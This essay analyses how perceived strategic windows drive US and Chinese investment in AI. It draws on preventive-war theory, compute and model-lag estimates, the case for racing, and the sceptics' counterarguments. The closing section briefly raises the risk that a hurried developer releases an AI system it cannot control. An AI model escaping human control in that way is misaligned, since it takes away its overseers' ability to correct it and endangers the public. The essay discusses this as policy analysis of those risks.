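# How Perceived Strategic Windows Drive State and Company Investment in AI

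## Strategic windows and how belief in one reaches a budget

A strategic window is a period in which a state or company believes it has a temporary advantage over a rival or faces a temporary danger from one. The idea comes from the study of war, where scholars use it to explain why governments sometimes fight earlier than they need to. It now also appears in arguments about funding for artificial intelligence. American officials and AI companies often say that the United States is a few months ahead of China, that the lead may not last, and that the country should therefore hurry. Whether such a belief is true is a separate question from whether it increases spending, but people often confuse the two.

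### Two kinds of window

In *Causes of War* (1999), the political scientist Stephen Van Evera lists shifts in the relative power of states among five conditions that make war more likely. These shifts open two kinds of window. In a window of opportunity, a side has an advantage that will shrink if it waits. In a window of vulnerability (a phrase from the American missile debates of the 1970s), a side is exposed to a rival until it finishes some countermeasure.

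One side can face both at once, as Japan did in 1941. A secret naval build-up had given it superiority in the Pacific, but American shipbuilding was going to erase that within about three years. An American oil embargo would also leave its fleet without fuel within two years. Japan's leaders attacked a country with ten times their industrial power, and they decided so hastily that they seem never to have seriously discussed whether they could win.

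The preventive motive is the wish to act now because the balance of power is expected to be worse later. Jack Levy's *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987) traces it to leaders' perception that their state is declining relative to a rising adversary, and their fear of the consequences. Levy argues that the motive is stronger when leaders expect a faster decline, expect to end up further behind and think a future war is more likely. Because the motive depends on expectations, a mistaken forecast can produce it as easily as a correct one.

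Pre-emption differs from prevention, though newspapers use the words interchangeably. Levy explains in a later commentary that a pre-emptive attack responds to an assault the attacker thinks is imminent, and aims to gain the advantage of moving first. Both sides can want that advantage, but only the declining side has a preventive motive, while the rising side would rather wait. Better warning systems can therefore calm a pre-emptive crisis but don't reduce a preventive motive, since the declining side is worried about a trend everyone can already see.

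### Why the rising side's promises do not help

War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so there is always some division that would leave both better off than fighting. They may still fail to agree on one, even if both see the shift coming, because the rising side would have to promise today not to use its strength later. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both states would prefer such a guarantee to a war but know it will be worthless once the rising state is dominant. Scholars call this the commitment problem.

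Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out when a shift in power leads to war. Two states divide a flow of benefits worth 1 in every period. Either can start a war. The winner takes the whole flow permanently, but the war destroys a fraction *d* of it. The rising state would win a war today with probability *p*. From the next period on, that probability rises to *p* + Δ.

Suppose the declining state waits. Once the shift has happened it must hand over at least (*p* + Δ)(1 − *d*) of each period's benefits, because the riser could get that much by fighting. If it fights today instead, it can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) per period. When both states care enough about the future, the comparison comes down to one condition: the declining state prefers war if

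Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

If war would destroy a fifth of the benefits, the other side attacks only if the riser's chance of winning is set to jump by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half, no jump is large enough to make it attack. Both sides in the model are well informed and rational, and war results from a shift in power that is large and fast relative to what war would destroy. This is some reason to expect rivals with nuclear weapons to respond to a window with spending more often than with an attack.

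The basic model, however, leaves out the cost of military spending. Powell includes it in a second argument, in which a state may choose war because maintaining the forces needed to deter its rival indefinitely would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat.

### Do states act on windows?

Richard Ned Lebow asked in a 1984 article, *Windows of Opportunity*, whether states act on such windows. Later scholars have given different answers. Randall Schweller argued in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) that power shifts have only sometimes ended in war, and that no democracy had ever started a preventive war. Van Evera's lecture notes, *Military Power and the Causes of War* (2018), list Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956 and the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as preventive wars. The invasion of Iraq came after Schweller wrote, but the attack on Egypt came before, so the disagreement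 is partly about what counts as a preventive war by a democracy.

Part of the difficulty is that "acting on a window" can mean investing in one's own strength, trying to slow the rival down, or attacking. Research on war mostly tests for attack, or for diplomacy that risks it, so a government that responds by investing may look in those studies as if it did nothing. For example, US officials who thought the country dangerously weak in 1950 more than tripled defence spending, from $13.1 billion that year to $46.6 billion in 1954. President Eisenhower briefly wondered about preventive war but did not start one. A study that tests only for attack would therefore record no response to the window, even though the window may have raised spending a great deal. The Korean War also broke out in 1950, however, and would have raised the budget anyway.

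Investing or slowing the rival down is milder than attacking, but the rival still has to interpret the move. No authority stands above states to protect them, so each looks after its own safety, and the steps it takes can make the other side less safe and provoke a response. This is called the security dilemma, and Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) is the classic treatment of it.

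### The present gap between American and Chinese AI

The strategic window people argue about in AI is mostly a lead in frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Analysts measure this lead by how many months the follower needs to reach the leader's present level. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that also makes podcasts about AI risk, reports that the best Chinese models score about as well across dozens of tests as American ones did six and a half months earlier. The newsletter ChinaTalk cites an average lag of about seven months from the research group Epoch AI, then adds two months because American companies often keep their best models in-house before release.

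The other common yardstick is compute, the chips and processing capacity that developers use to train and run models. Published compute ratios differ widely, mainly because they measure different things.

- About 9 to 1 is the national ratio that Avi Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, uses for the United States against China. Between one leading American company and one Chinese counterpart he puts the ratio at only about 3.5 to 1.
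- About 11 to 1 appears in Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the company that makes the Claude models. It is a projection by an outside study, and it holds only if Washington tightens its controls on Chinese access to American compute.
- About 16 to 1 is an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. As ChinaTalk describes it, it compares the top American AI companies with the Chinese ones and includes the compute that the Chinese companies rent abroad.

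80,000 Hours also gives a ratio of about 50 to 1 for the AI computing power that the United States and China each *make*. China has far more than it makes because it buys, smuggles and rents American chips.

The two measures do not agree well. The Institute for Progress would expect an American lead of about 13 months based on compute alone, roughly twice the observed lead. It attributes the difference to distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

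### From belief to budget

A belief about a rival leads to spending through roughly five steps: an estimate of the rival, a projection, a claim about what the gap means, advocacy, and finally an appropriation or a company budget. Each step can go wrong independently, and an early error tends to pass through later steps unnoticed.

Estimates go wrong when an analyst dates models by their public release or misstates what a number measures. The second mistake has already happened with the 16 to 1 ratio, which ChinaTalk uses to compare companies. 80,000 Hours uses what looks like the same figure to compare the two countries' computing power. The mistake can be an honest one, but it could lead a reader to believe in a national advantage almost twice as large as Parrack's.

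Projections add an assumption about the future that is easy to drop when quoting the result, as anyone who cites 11 to 1 as a present fact has done. A subtler mistake is to assume that a follower will keep its recent pace after it takes the lead. Chinese companies gain some of their speed by distilling American models and copying methods that others have already paid to prove. ChinaTalk calls this drafting, after the cyclist who rides in another's slipstream. If the Chinese companies took the lead, they would lose that advantage.

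A six-month lead on a set of tests is not the same as a six-month lead in military or economic power, and the people who cite the number disagree about how to convert it. Parrack thinks the lead in models matters less than the lead in compute, which he expects to last for years. If he is right, a shrinking gap between models is a poor reason for alarm. Anthropic ranks model intelligence first but grants that China could make up for weaker models by putting them to use faster.

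Some of the people who make these estimates have an interest in the policies they argue for. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". 80,000 Hours points out that he also pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales, and that The New York Times found he held stakes in 449 AI-related companies while he shaped policy. Sacks says that ethics officials approved his position. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, has called China "nanoseconds behind" and wants to sell it more chips. Anthropic also has an interest, since the restrictions it asks for would fall on its Chinese competitors. These interests are a reason to check the estimates against those of someone who doesn't benefit from the gap seeming short or frightening, though they don't make the estimates false.

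At the last step, the budget, money can arrive after the window has closed or pay for something that doesn't affect the gap. Observers can also credit the window with spending that would have happened anyway. Amazon, for instance, says it will not have enough computing power to meet its customers' demand this year or next. A company in that position has reason to buy chips whatever China does, so a speech about the race with China would be weak evidence of why it bought them.

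### What a shrinking lead is worth

If a leader is six months ahead and loses one month of that lead every quarter, the lead will be gone in 18 months. If a programme would add one month to the lead, at the same price whenever the leader buys it, should the leader buy it today or in a year?

If the lead has a steady value while it lasts but does not grow, the case for buying early is weaker than talk of a closing window suggests. The extra month moves the end of the lead from 18 months from today to 21, whether the buyer pays for it now or in a year. Buying now also puts the buyer one month further ahead during that year, which may or may not be worth paying for early.

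The case for spending now becomes strong if a lead compounds. If better models speed up the leader's own research, for example, any extra month of lead might grow by a fifth each quarter. A month bought today would then grow to about three months by the time the original lead would have run out, while a month bought a year later would grow to less than one and a half. By waiting a year, the leader would get about half as much extra lead for the same money.

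The lead may also soon stop mattering, for example if in nine months both sides will have models good enough for the task at stake. A programme that takes a year to show results would then bring no benefit, however fast the gap is closing. All three cases use the same forecast of the gap and differ only in what they assume a lead does.

Anthropic argues that a lead in AI compounds, because more compute lets a company run more experiments and find better algorithms, and AI systems that do research will speed up this cycle. It says that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they act while the "window of opportunity" is open. It mainly recommends slowing the rival, through tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, but also calls for faster adoption at home. Parrack accepts the mechanism but thinks the effect is smaller. Because research does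 not divide neatly among many machines, he estimates that a 3.5-fold edge in compute makes research only about 1.9 times as fast.

### What the disagreement turns on

There are four broad views on how to respond to such a window. One is to invest faster while the lead lasts. A second is that the window is exaggerated, a third is that racing to use it makes both sides less safe, and a fourth is that the leader should give up part of its lead to be more careful. People who accept every figure above can still hold any of these views, depending on how they answer a few questions.

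The case for investing faster largely depends on a small lead compounding, because otherwise a month gained later would help nearly as much. The history of war gives some reason to doubt that governments and companies perceive gaps correctly, since Van Evera concludes that windows are "common in perception, rare in reality". If these perceptions don't affect spending, and budgets would have grown just as fast without the rival, then correcting an inflated estimate of the gap will save very little, and there is much less reason to fear that talk of a gap feeds an arms race.

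Software may not behave like a stockpile of weapons. Inspectors can count missiles, and a rival cannot learn how to build one from a missile in its silo. But by querying a public AI model, a rival may come close to learning how to build its own. The more a follower depends on the leader in this way, the less the leader's advantage shrinks if it slows down, and the less useful past arms programmes are as a guide to AI.

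## The case for investing faster while the lead lasts

People who want the United States to invest faster believe that AI will soon decide economic and military power. They think America is ahead, but not by much, and that an advantage gained now is worth more than the same advantage gained later. They also expect China to keep going whatever America does, so slowing down would only change who gets there first. By investing, they mean spending money, but also removing rules that delay data centres, using AI in the armed forces, and keeping American chips and models away from Chinese companies.

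### From an essay to official policy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early version of the argument in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought it plausible that by 2027 AI models could do the work of an AI researcher. Running huge numbers of them might then compress a decade of progress into a year, giving the first country to do so a decisive military advantage. His forecasts have a mixed record so far. Companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, as he expected, but his date for automated researchers hasn't arrived yet. He also expected the US government to take over advanced AI development by 2027 or 2028, but in September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still crediting the American lead to private companies, according to IANS's *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028*.

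A year after the essay, the idea of a race was official policy. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), subtitled *Winning the Race*, compares AI to the space race and predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards. It recommends exempting data centres from some environmental reviews, opening federal land to them and expanding the power grid. It also calls for agreements that would give the military priority access to commercial computing in a national emergency. Most of these measures remove obstacles for private companies and need little public money.

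### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic expects "transformative AI", meaning something like a data centre full of geniuses, by 2028. Its May 2026 paper describes two ways the competition could stand by then.

In the first scenario, Washington has stopped Chinese companies from getting American chips and copying American models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. When an American company makes a big advance in 2028, China has nothing like it until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use that time to set rules for AI and repair their software. In the second scenario, Washington has done nothing. Chinese models are a few months behind, but China puts them to use faster at home, and Chinese companies sell cheap AI to much of the world.

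Anthropic cites Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected partners in April 2026, to show why first access matters. Firefox's developers used it to help fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure.

Anthropic also thinks a larger lead would make AI safer. When rivals are level, companies feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A lead only helps if the leader uses it to be careful. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development.

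The paper asks for three kinds of policy:

- Washington should tighten chip controls. That means acting against smuggling, Chinese use of data centres abroad, and sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment. The House of Representatives passed a bill on the data centres by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it when Anthropic published.
- Congress should make it clear that copying a model through unauthorised distillation is illegal, and help American companies share information about it.
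- The government should promote American AI abroad, so that other countries do not come to depend on Chinese chips and models.

### What officials said in 2026

When David Sacks said in June 2026 that "every month counts", he was arguing against an agency that would approve AI models as the FDA approves drugs, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. He put the American lead at six to nine months. Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race* records that in early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, he had put it at three to six months and said that China was catching up "very, very fast". By his own estimates, then, the lead had grown. He was alarmed again in July 2026, when a Chinese model, Kimi K3, came first in a ranking of coding ability. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*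 (2026) describes how he used that result to argue for a hands-off approach. If he favors light regulation whether the lead is longer or shorter, its length can't be his main reason.

Bessent and President Trump describe higher stakes. The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race* quotes Bessent as saying on 8 September that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away in AI. He has also said that America can't pause because China won't, according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) reports that when a reporter asked Trump on 13 September whether the industry should slow down, he said that "whoever wins AI wins".

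Bessent also argues that the lead helps with diplomacy. In May he said Beijing wanted to discuss AI safety only because of that lead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). The two governments have since set up a dialogue on testing models and reporting serious incidents. It includes no commitment to slow down (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). China agreed to talk while it was behind, which fits Bessent's explanation, but it has its own worries about American models and might have agreed anyway.

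Trump talks as if the AI race will end with a winner. Anthropic says the word "race" is misleading because the competition will continue without either side winning for good. If the race does end, being slightly ahead at that moment decides who wins, but if it doesn't, a lead is worth only what the leader can do with it while it lasts.

### Why a lead might grow

Bessent expects the American share of the world's computing power to rise from 50% in 2025 to 80% in 2028, with China at 15%. Anthropic also thinks the gap is widening, and cites an analysis in which Huawei makes 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. A growing advantage would not normally be a reason to hurry, so the case for speed must be either that Chinese companies can work around the gap or that the next few years matter more than later ones because a lead builds on itself.

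The second explanation is the compounding argument, in which more compute lets developers run more experiments, experiments yield better algorithms, and better models take over more of the research. More compute also improves models directly, because performance rises fairly predictably as developers add chips and data. Better models then earn more money, which pays for more chips.

Anthropic adds that a government can deploy a new capability, such as better targeting or control of drone swarms, "in weeks, not years". If so, a lead in AI models would quickly produce a military advantage.

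If AI speeds up AI research equally for both sides, the leader's advantage becomes more valuable without becoming longer. Suppose American and Chinese companies follow the same path six months apart. If capability doubles every year, American models are about 1.4 times as capable as Chinese ones. If AI then speeds up research so much that capability doubles every three months, American models are four times as capable as Chinese ones, but China is still six months behind.

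The lead will grow only if American companies make the same progress in less time than Chinese companies later take. More compute could let them do this, and so could making their work harder to copy. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates, as a rule of thumb, that ten times the compute adds one to two years to a lead. Anthropic projects that America would have 11 times as much compute as China if Washington tightens its controls. A lead of 12 to 24 months is therefore about what compute alone would give America if Chinese companies could no longer make up the difference by copying American work or renting compute. Only Anthropic's further claim, that the lead would keep growing, depends on the feedback loop.

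### What each proposal depends on

Acting this year makes most sense if transformative AI arrives around 2028. New controls take time to work, and a lead that appears in 2030 would come too late to affect what happens in 2028. If transformative AI arrives five years later, there is more time to learn which controls work, and the argument for hurrying depends on the lead compounding.

Chip controls are useful if a shortage of compute holds Chinese companies back and Washington can enforce the rules. Executives at leading Chinese AI companies complain about the shortage themselves, which is good evidence that it exists. Enforcement looks much less certain. The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) reports that a White House official accused Moonshot, the company behind Kimi K3, of illegally obtaining Nvidia chips and using them remotely through Thailand. If the accusation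 is true, Moonshot almost matched the best American models while the controls were in force.

The case for lighter regulation assumes that regulation slows American companies down. That is plausible for data centres, which need permits and power, but less plausible for federal rules on the models themselves. When Sacks gave his warning in June, Trump had just signed an order setting up a voluntary scheme for companies to share advanced models with the government before release.

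The claim that AI can be adopted in weeks matters most for military investment, and it is probably true of some uses and false of others. An intelligence agency that already breaks into computer networks could start using a better model for finding software flaws almost at once, but an army would first have to test equipment, train soldiers and change its tactics. The White House names slow adoption, especially in large organisations, as the bottleneck to benefiting from AI. Anthropic's second scenario also depends on China gaining an advantage by adopting AI faster, which would be impossible if everyone could adopt it in weeks. Where adoption is slow, money for training and testing may add more to military strength than a few extra months of lead in models.

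### Is the lead compounding yet?

The best evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development comes from the companies. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. This share measures who does the work, not how quickly it gets done. If those tasks used to take up 26% of researchers' time and now took none, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic also found that month that the pace of progress had not doubled in any sustained way, which is consistent with this estimate.

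Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong the feedback would have to be for progress to keep speeding up on its own. They multiply three quantities:

- the percentage by which algorithms improve when research effort rises by 1%
- the percentage by which effective research effort rises when models become 1% more capable
- the percentage by which models become more capable when algorithms improve by 1%

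If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even if nobody adds researchers or chips. If it is below 1, progress slows unless somebody keeps adding them.

To put numbers on this, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. The product reaches 1 if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate is that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared. They conclude that AI progress isn't yet sustaining its own acceleration, but they see signs that the figure is rising and don't rule out that it will reach 15% soon.

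A loop below the threshold still amplifies improvements in algorithms. At 9% the product is about 0.6, so each improvement leads to another about three-fifths as large. If the loop's strength stayed constant, the total would eventually reach about 2.5 times the first improvement. That would magnify an American advantage in research but wouldn't make it grow without limit.

The need for chips to run experiments may limit the feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If experiments continue to need that much compute, even very clever AI researchers will spend much of their time waiting for chips. Progress would then be less explosive, but the side with more chips would keep its advantage. A weak feedback loop would therefore count against Aschenbrenner's forecast but may help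 people who want to protect the American lead in compute.

AI might also get much better at improving algorithms without getting much better at anything else, which Cunningham and colleagues call a narrow acceleration. This would widen the gap on some tests but do little for the economy, and presumably little for most military work.

Better data could settle whether AI progress is sustaining itself. Outside estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 3-fold to 10-fold a year, and there are no public figures on how much computing power AI systems use for research. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish their rate of algorithmic progress, how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI systems that do research, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

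Even those figures wouldn't show whether the American lead is getting longer, which would require tracking the gap in months as American companies automate more of their research. If the automated share keeps rising and Chinese models still match American ones six or seven months later, the lead isn't lengthening, though each month of it may be worth more.

Companies hold most of this information, and Anthropic sells the models whose lead it wants the government to protect. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares its beliefs about China to religious dogma in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. But Anthropic's commercial interest doesn't refute its argument, and outsiders can check many of its claims, including those about Huawei's chip production and smuggling prosecutions. They can't check Claude's share of Anthropic's research, and Anthropic used its own models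 to rate it.

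## The case that the window is exaggerated

Sceptics mostly accept that American models are some months ahead of Chinese ones but doubt that the lead makes much difference. Jeffrey Ding thinks armies and economies absorb new technology too slowly for a short lead to matter. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, thinks China isn't trying to win the race that Americans describe. Other critics point out that people who warn of a closing gap often profit from the warning. Each argument could be right even if the others are wrong.

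In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, Paul Scharre objected to the phrase "arms race" because AI isn't a weapon. He compared it to electricity and the internal combustion engine, which have uses in almost every industry. But he thought countries might be racing to adopt AI, and that military competition over it carried risks.

### How slowly armies absorb technology

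Ding traces Anthropic's "weeks, not years" claim to a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing weapons has shrunk to weeks. He replies in ChinAI that people have exaggerated the role of AI in drones. Improving a drone that soldiers already fly is also much easier than reorganising an army around a new technology.

For his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding examined more than ten general-purpose technologies, which have uses across the whole economy, and found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and it affected them mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than new weapons. If AI follows the same path, most of its effect on national power is at least ten years away, and a lead of six or seven months today will make little difference.

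A huge change can happen slowly. Scharre notes that in 1790 Europe produced about a quarter of the world's manufactured goods and China about a third. By 1900 Europe produced 62% and China 6%. China lost a great deal by industrialising late, but it fell behind over a century, so getting each invention a few months sooner would hardly have helped.

Armies today also seem slow to adopt AI. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, quotes former defence official Aaron Estes as saying that most military AI projects get stuck between the prototype and something troops can trust. These projects need clean data, secure places to run, clear rules about who is responsible, and connections to old systems, none of which a better model provides. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, for example, gives access only through the cloud, so nobody can build OpenAI's models into weapons or field equipment.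 The Pentagon also fell out with Anthropic, which refused to lift its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

One objection is that AI could spread faster than electricity did because it is software. Electricity needed power stations, wiring and rebuilt factories, while a company can sometimes switch to a better AI model in an afternoon. AI that writes software could also help install itself. One reader complained that Ding had hardly considered AI that improves itself.

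Ding discusses one example, a team of three engineers at OpenAI who set out to build a software product without writing any of the code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up bad AI output, and their main job became designing the environments and feedback that the AI agents needed. Ding infers that a whole army would find such changes far harder. He is probably right, but the example shows only that adoption takes effort, not that it takes decades.

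There are also signs of fast adoption. Claude's share of Anthropic's own research is growing quickly, but Anthropic is about as willing to adopt AI as any company. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already make wide use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Businesses choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. But a business that replaces one model with a cheaper one hasn't changed much about how it works.

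Ding's argument is weakest for military jobs that specialists already do at a computer. Carlos Perez, a security researcher whom The Cipher Brief also interviewed, says armed forces already use AI operationally for intelligence and planning. A lead of a few months could matter in that work even if it matters very little to an infantry brigade.

Whether a policy's benefits outweigh its drawbacks also depends on how soon AI matters. Ding warns that chip controls push China to build its own advanced chips and to arrange its supply chains so that Washington can't disrupt them. Those drawbacks may come too late to make a difference if AI decides the balance of power by 2028, but if that takes until the late 2030s, the United States could have given up its leverage before it needed it.

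### Is China in the same race?

Much of the American argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental tasks. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) define a racer as a country that makes decisions about advanced AI mainly to get AGI before anyone else. They point out that the case for racing depends on the assumption that a rival is racing or soon will be. When they wrote, they did not think a race had begun.

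In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025), an article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke found that China's leaders have not made AGI a national goal and that most of the country's influential policy advisers doubt AGI is close. The government has concentrated on getting businesses to use AI, through a programme called AI+, and shows no sign of running anything like the Manhattan Project. They conclude that the race to AGI is between American companies.

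Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) cites newer documents. China's AI+ plan never mentions AGI, and the Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", where the Chinese term suggests something closer to "general-purpose AI". The government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a large state programme to build AGI would need. The article draws on a forthcoming paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it isn't fully independent support.

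In *China is running multiple AI races* (Brookings, 2026), Kyle Chan similarly argues that Chinese policymakers and companies care more about making models efficient, getting people to use them and building AI into physical products than about reaching AGI. But he attributes this partly to a shortage of chips and capital, and he notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about AGI. If these shortages keep China out of a race to AGI, it might join once it has enough chips, but more chips would make less difference if its leaders have other goals.

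Evidence from the end of 2026 complicates the picture:

- On 16 October, China proposed export controls on its most advanced AI. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) explains that they would cover models that rank in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, as well as very large models trained on sensitive data. Open-source technology would be exempt or get easier licensing. The commerce ministry says that it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that in recent years the same list has mostly held technologies that give China leverage over other countries, such as rare-earth processing.
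- In November, a congressional commission reported that the Chinese army is seeking Nvidia's best chips for military AI, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026). It also found that the gap in computing power remains significant.
- The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that China gives away open-weight models as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on them, with support from state policy and capital.

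China treats AI as more than just another industrial tool. Its government evidently thinks its best models are worth guarding, and its army wants AI. But this isn't a crash programme for AGI. A government that wanted AGI above all else would be unlikely to give its own companies more paperwork, and a strategy of making other countries dependent on Chinese models is a way of competing for customers.

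China's real aims could differ from its published ones. Xi Jinping said in July that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), but he would have reason to say that whatever he was planning. The Manhattan Project was kept secret, but a Chinese AGI programme would be harder to hide because China is short of advanced chips and the government would probably have to take them from companies that are already complaining about the shortage. Outsiders could miss a small programme more easily than one big enough to overtake the United States.

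The claim that China has no crash programme holds up, at least on the public evidence, but it is less reassuring than it sounds. Chinese companies can close the gap in models without an order from Beijing, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 nearly closed it in July. And if Ding is right that adoption matters more than invention, a China that concentrates on adoption is competing in the more important area.

Ding answers that China is bad at adopting technology. For example, Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, and he finds that China's army uses civilian technology less efficiently than America's. The evidence on AI is less clear. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that surveys comparing AI use in the two countries give contradictory results depending on what they count. The two arguments for calm are consistent only if Ding is right about China's weakness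 at adoption, and nobody has good enough data to be sure.

### What losing would mean

The political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not let one nuclear power conquer another (in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, 2025). He disagrees with Bessent, who thinks that nothing else would matter if China got AGI first.

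Nuclear weapons let a country destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. To escape that threat, a country with AGI would have to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once or stop almost all of them from arriving. Fearon thinks it could do neither reliably. A disarming strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and bombers at the same moment, and thousands of steps would have to work together without a realistic test beforehand. The rival could also add decoys. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't stop a bomb smuggled into a port.

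Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy. The United States has thousands more warheads but still can't safely invade it or make it stop developing nuclear weapons, and an economic boom from AGI wouldn't change that. In terms of Robert Powell's model, he is saying that even a big lead in AI would barely change either side's chance of conquering the other, while a war would still destroy almost everything they were fighting over.

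Fearon's argument is a good answer to the fear that the country in second place will be at the winner's mercy. It doesn't cover countries without nuclear weapons, or territory that a nuclear power cares about less than its own survival. Fearon mentions Taiwan, where better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack. A short lead might matter there if the defenders had no time to adapt. His argument also rests on reasoning about physics, information and organisations, since nobody can test what AGI would do. Karl Mueller argues in another chapter that leaders might act on a fear of a disarming strike even if Fearon is right that such a strike is a fantasy.

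### Who benefits from the warning

Transformer, citing The New Yorker, reports that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". As of 2026, researchers looking for such a project still haven't found one. Earlier warnings of a missile gap, in the late 1950s, also went beyond the evidence.

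Many others have used the same warning. The defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI called for more military spending on AI to counter China while winning large Pentagon contracts. When California considered a bill in 2024 that would have required safety tests for powerful models, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's proposals for Trump's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in a request for looser copyright rules.

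These examples are weak evidence of the size of the gap, partly because the interests conflict. Anthropic and Nvidia want opposite policies on chip sales, yet each says its preferred policy would keep America ahead. The critics also have connections. Transformer discloses that its main funder also paid for some of the research groups that shaped President Biden's chip controls.

A more serious problem is that the predicted dates keep moving back. In January 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027. By May 2026, a paper from his company gave the date as 2028. Sixteen months had passed, but the date had moved back by at least a year, so it was hardly any closer. Ding says he has been hearing since 2017 that AGI is two years away.

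That record should lower anyone's confidence in 2028, but it doesn't show that the date is wrong. AI has also changed a great deal since the earlier forecasts. In 2017 no company had an AI system that could do a useful share of its research, and now Anthropic says it has one. The slipping dates are a bigger problem for budgeting than for the forecast. If officials approve emergency spending because they say the next two years are decisive, and say the same thing two years later, they never have to find out whether the first round of spending was worth it. They could avoid this by writing down in advance what they expect to see by 2028 and what they would cut if it didn't happen.

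### What armies could measure

The most useful number would be the age of the AI models that armed forces actually use. Suppose the best American models are seven months ahead of China's, but American units use models that are two years old. If Chinese units use models one year behind China's best, they are 19 months behind the American frontier, while American units are 24 months behind. The Chinese army would then have the better AI, and funding a newer American model would not change that until the Pentagon adopted new models faster.

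A model's age alone wouldn't be enough, because soldiers can have a new model on their computers and ignore it. Armies would need to record when a model became available, when it passed its tests and when half of the units meant to use it were doing so routinely. They would also need to compare units with and without the model in exercises, including some with the internet cut off. They should do both separately for intelligence, cyber operations, logistics and combat, since an average would hide the jobs where adoption is fast.

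If the delay were a few weeks in most of these jobs, Anthropic would be right and Ding's history would be a poor guide. If it were several years everywhere except intelligence and cyber operations, a six-month lead would matter in those two and almost nowhere else. Congress has already told the Pentagon to set up a department-wide system for assessing AI, which could collect the American data. The Chinese data would be much harder to get, and outsiders would probably have to piece it together from purchasing records and military exercises.

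## The case that racing through a window makes both sides less safe

Even if America's lead is real and worth having, hurrying could be the wrong way to use it. A country in a hurry may skip safety work and release an AI system it can't control. Its rival may hurry too, leaving the gap unchanged while both take more risks, or may attack the leading project before it succeeds. A country that starts a race can also lose it, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*.

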